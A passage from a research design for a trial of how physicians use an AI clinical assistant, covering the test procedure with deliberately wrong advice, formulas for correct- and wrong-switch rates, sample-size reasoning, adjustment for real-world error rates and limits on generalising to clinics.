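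4. Two weeks after the practice ends, they decide 12 new cases without the assistant. This is the delayed unaided test.
5. They then decide 24 new cases with the assistant. Its advice is wrong in six of them, three through a bad recommendation and three through an omission. The researchers correct these errors as soon as the session ends.

The wrong advice used in the test should come from the assistant's own past mistakes, along with the confidence it stated at the time. If researchers invented the errors and attached low confidence to them, the group shown the assistant's uncertainty would do well because the low confidence flagged the errors, which might not happen in practice.

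Only the judgment-first group records an answer before seeing the advice, but the researchers can estimate switch rates for all the groups. Let *u* be the share of decisions that are right without the assistant, *r* the share that are right with good advice, and *w* the share that are right with bad advice. Then:

**correct-switch rate = (r − u) ÷ (1 − u)**

**wrong-switch rate = (u − w) ÷ u**

If physicians are right 75 percent of the time unaided, 90 percent with good advice and 60 percent with bad advice, the correct-switch rate is 0.6 and the wrong-switch rate is 0.2. The formulas assume that physicians never abandon a right answer after good advice and never switch to a right answer after bad advice. The researchers could check whether this is roughly true using the answers recorded in the judgment-first group. They would also have to rotate the cases among the conditions so that each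 condition is equally difficult.

The trial needs about 130 physicians in each group, or 520 in all, to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in correct decisions when the advice is wrong. This sample size allows for three comparisons with the plain answer and assumes that six cases from one physician provide as much information as about four independent ones. The same trial could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points when the advice is right, and about 7 on the delayed test. It could still miss a small loss of skill.

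Finally, the researchers should adjust the results for how often the assistant is wrong in real use. Suppose that asking first raises the share of right decisions from 50 to 70 percent when the advice is wrong, but lowers it from 92 to 87 percent when the advice is right. In the trial, where a quarter of the advice is wrong, asking first raises the overall share by 1.25 percentage points. In a hospital where the assistant is wrong in one case in ten, it lowers the share by 2.5 points. It makes no overall difference when the assistant is wrong in one case in five. The researchers should repeat the calculation with the panel's harm ratings.

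Some of the results may not carry over to a clinic. Physicians may abandon a colleague's draft more readily than their own plan, and they can't examine the patient in a written case. A version of the assistant that does well should therefore go on to a field trial that tracks patient outcomes and randomly assigns whole clinics, so that colleagues in the same clinic use the same version.
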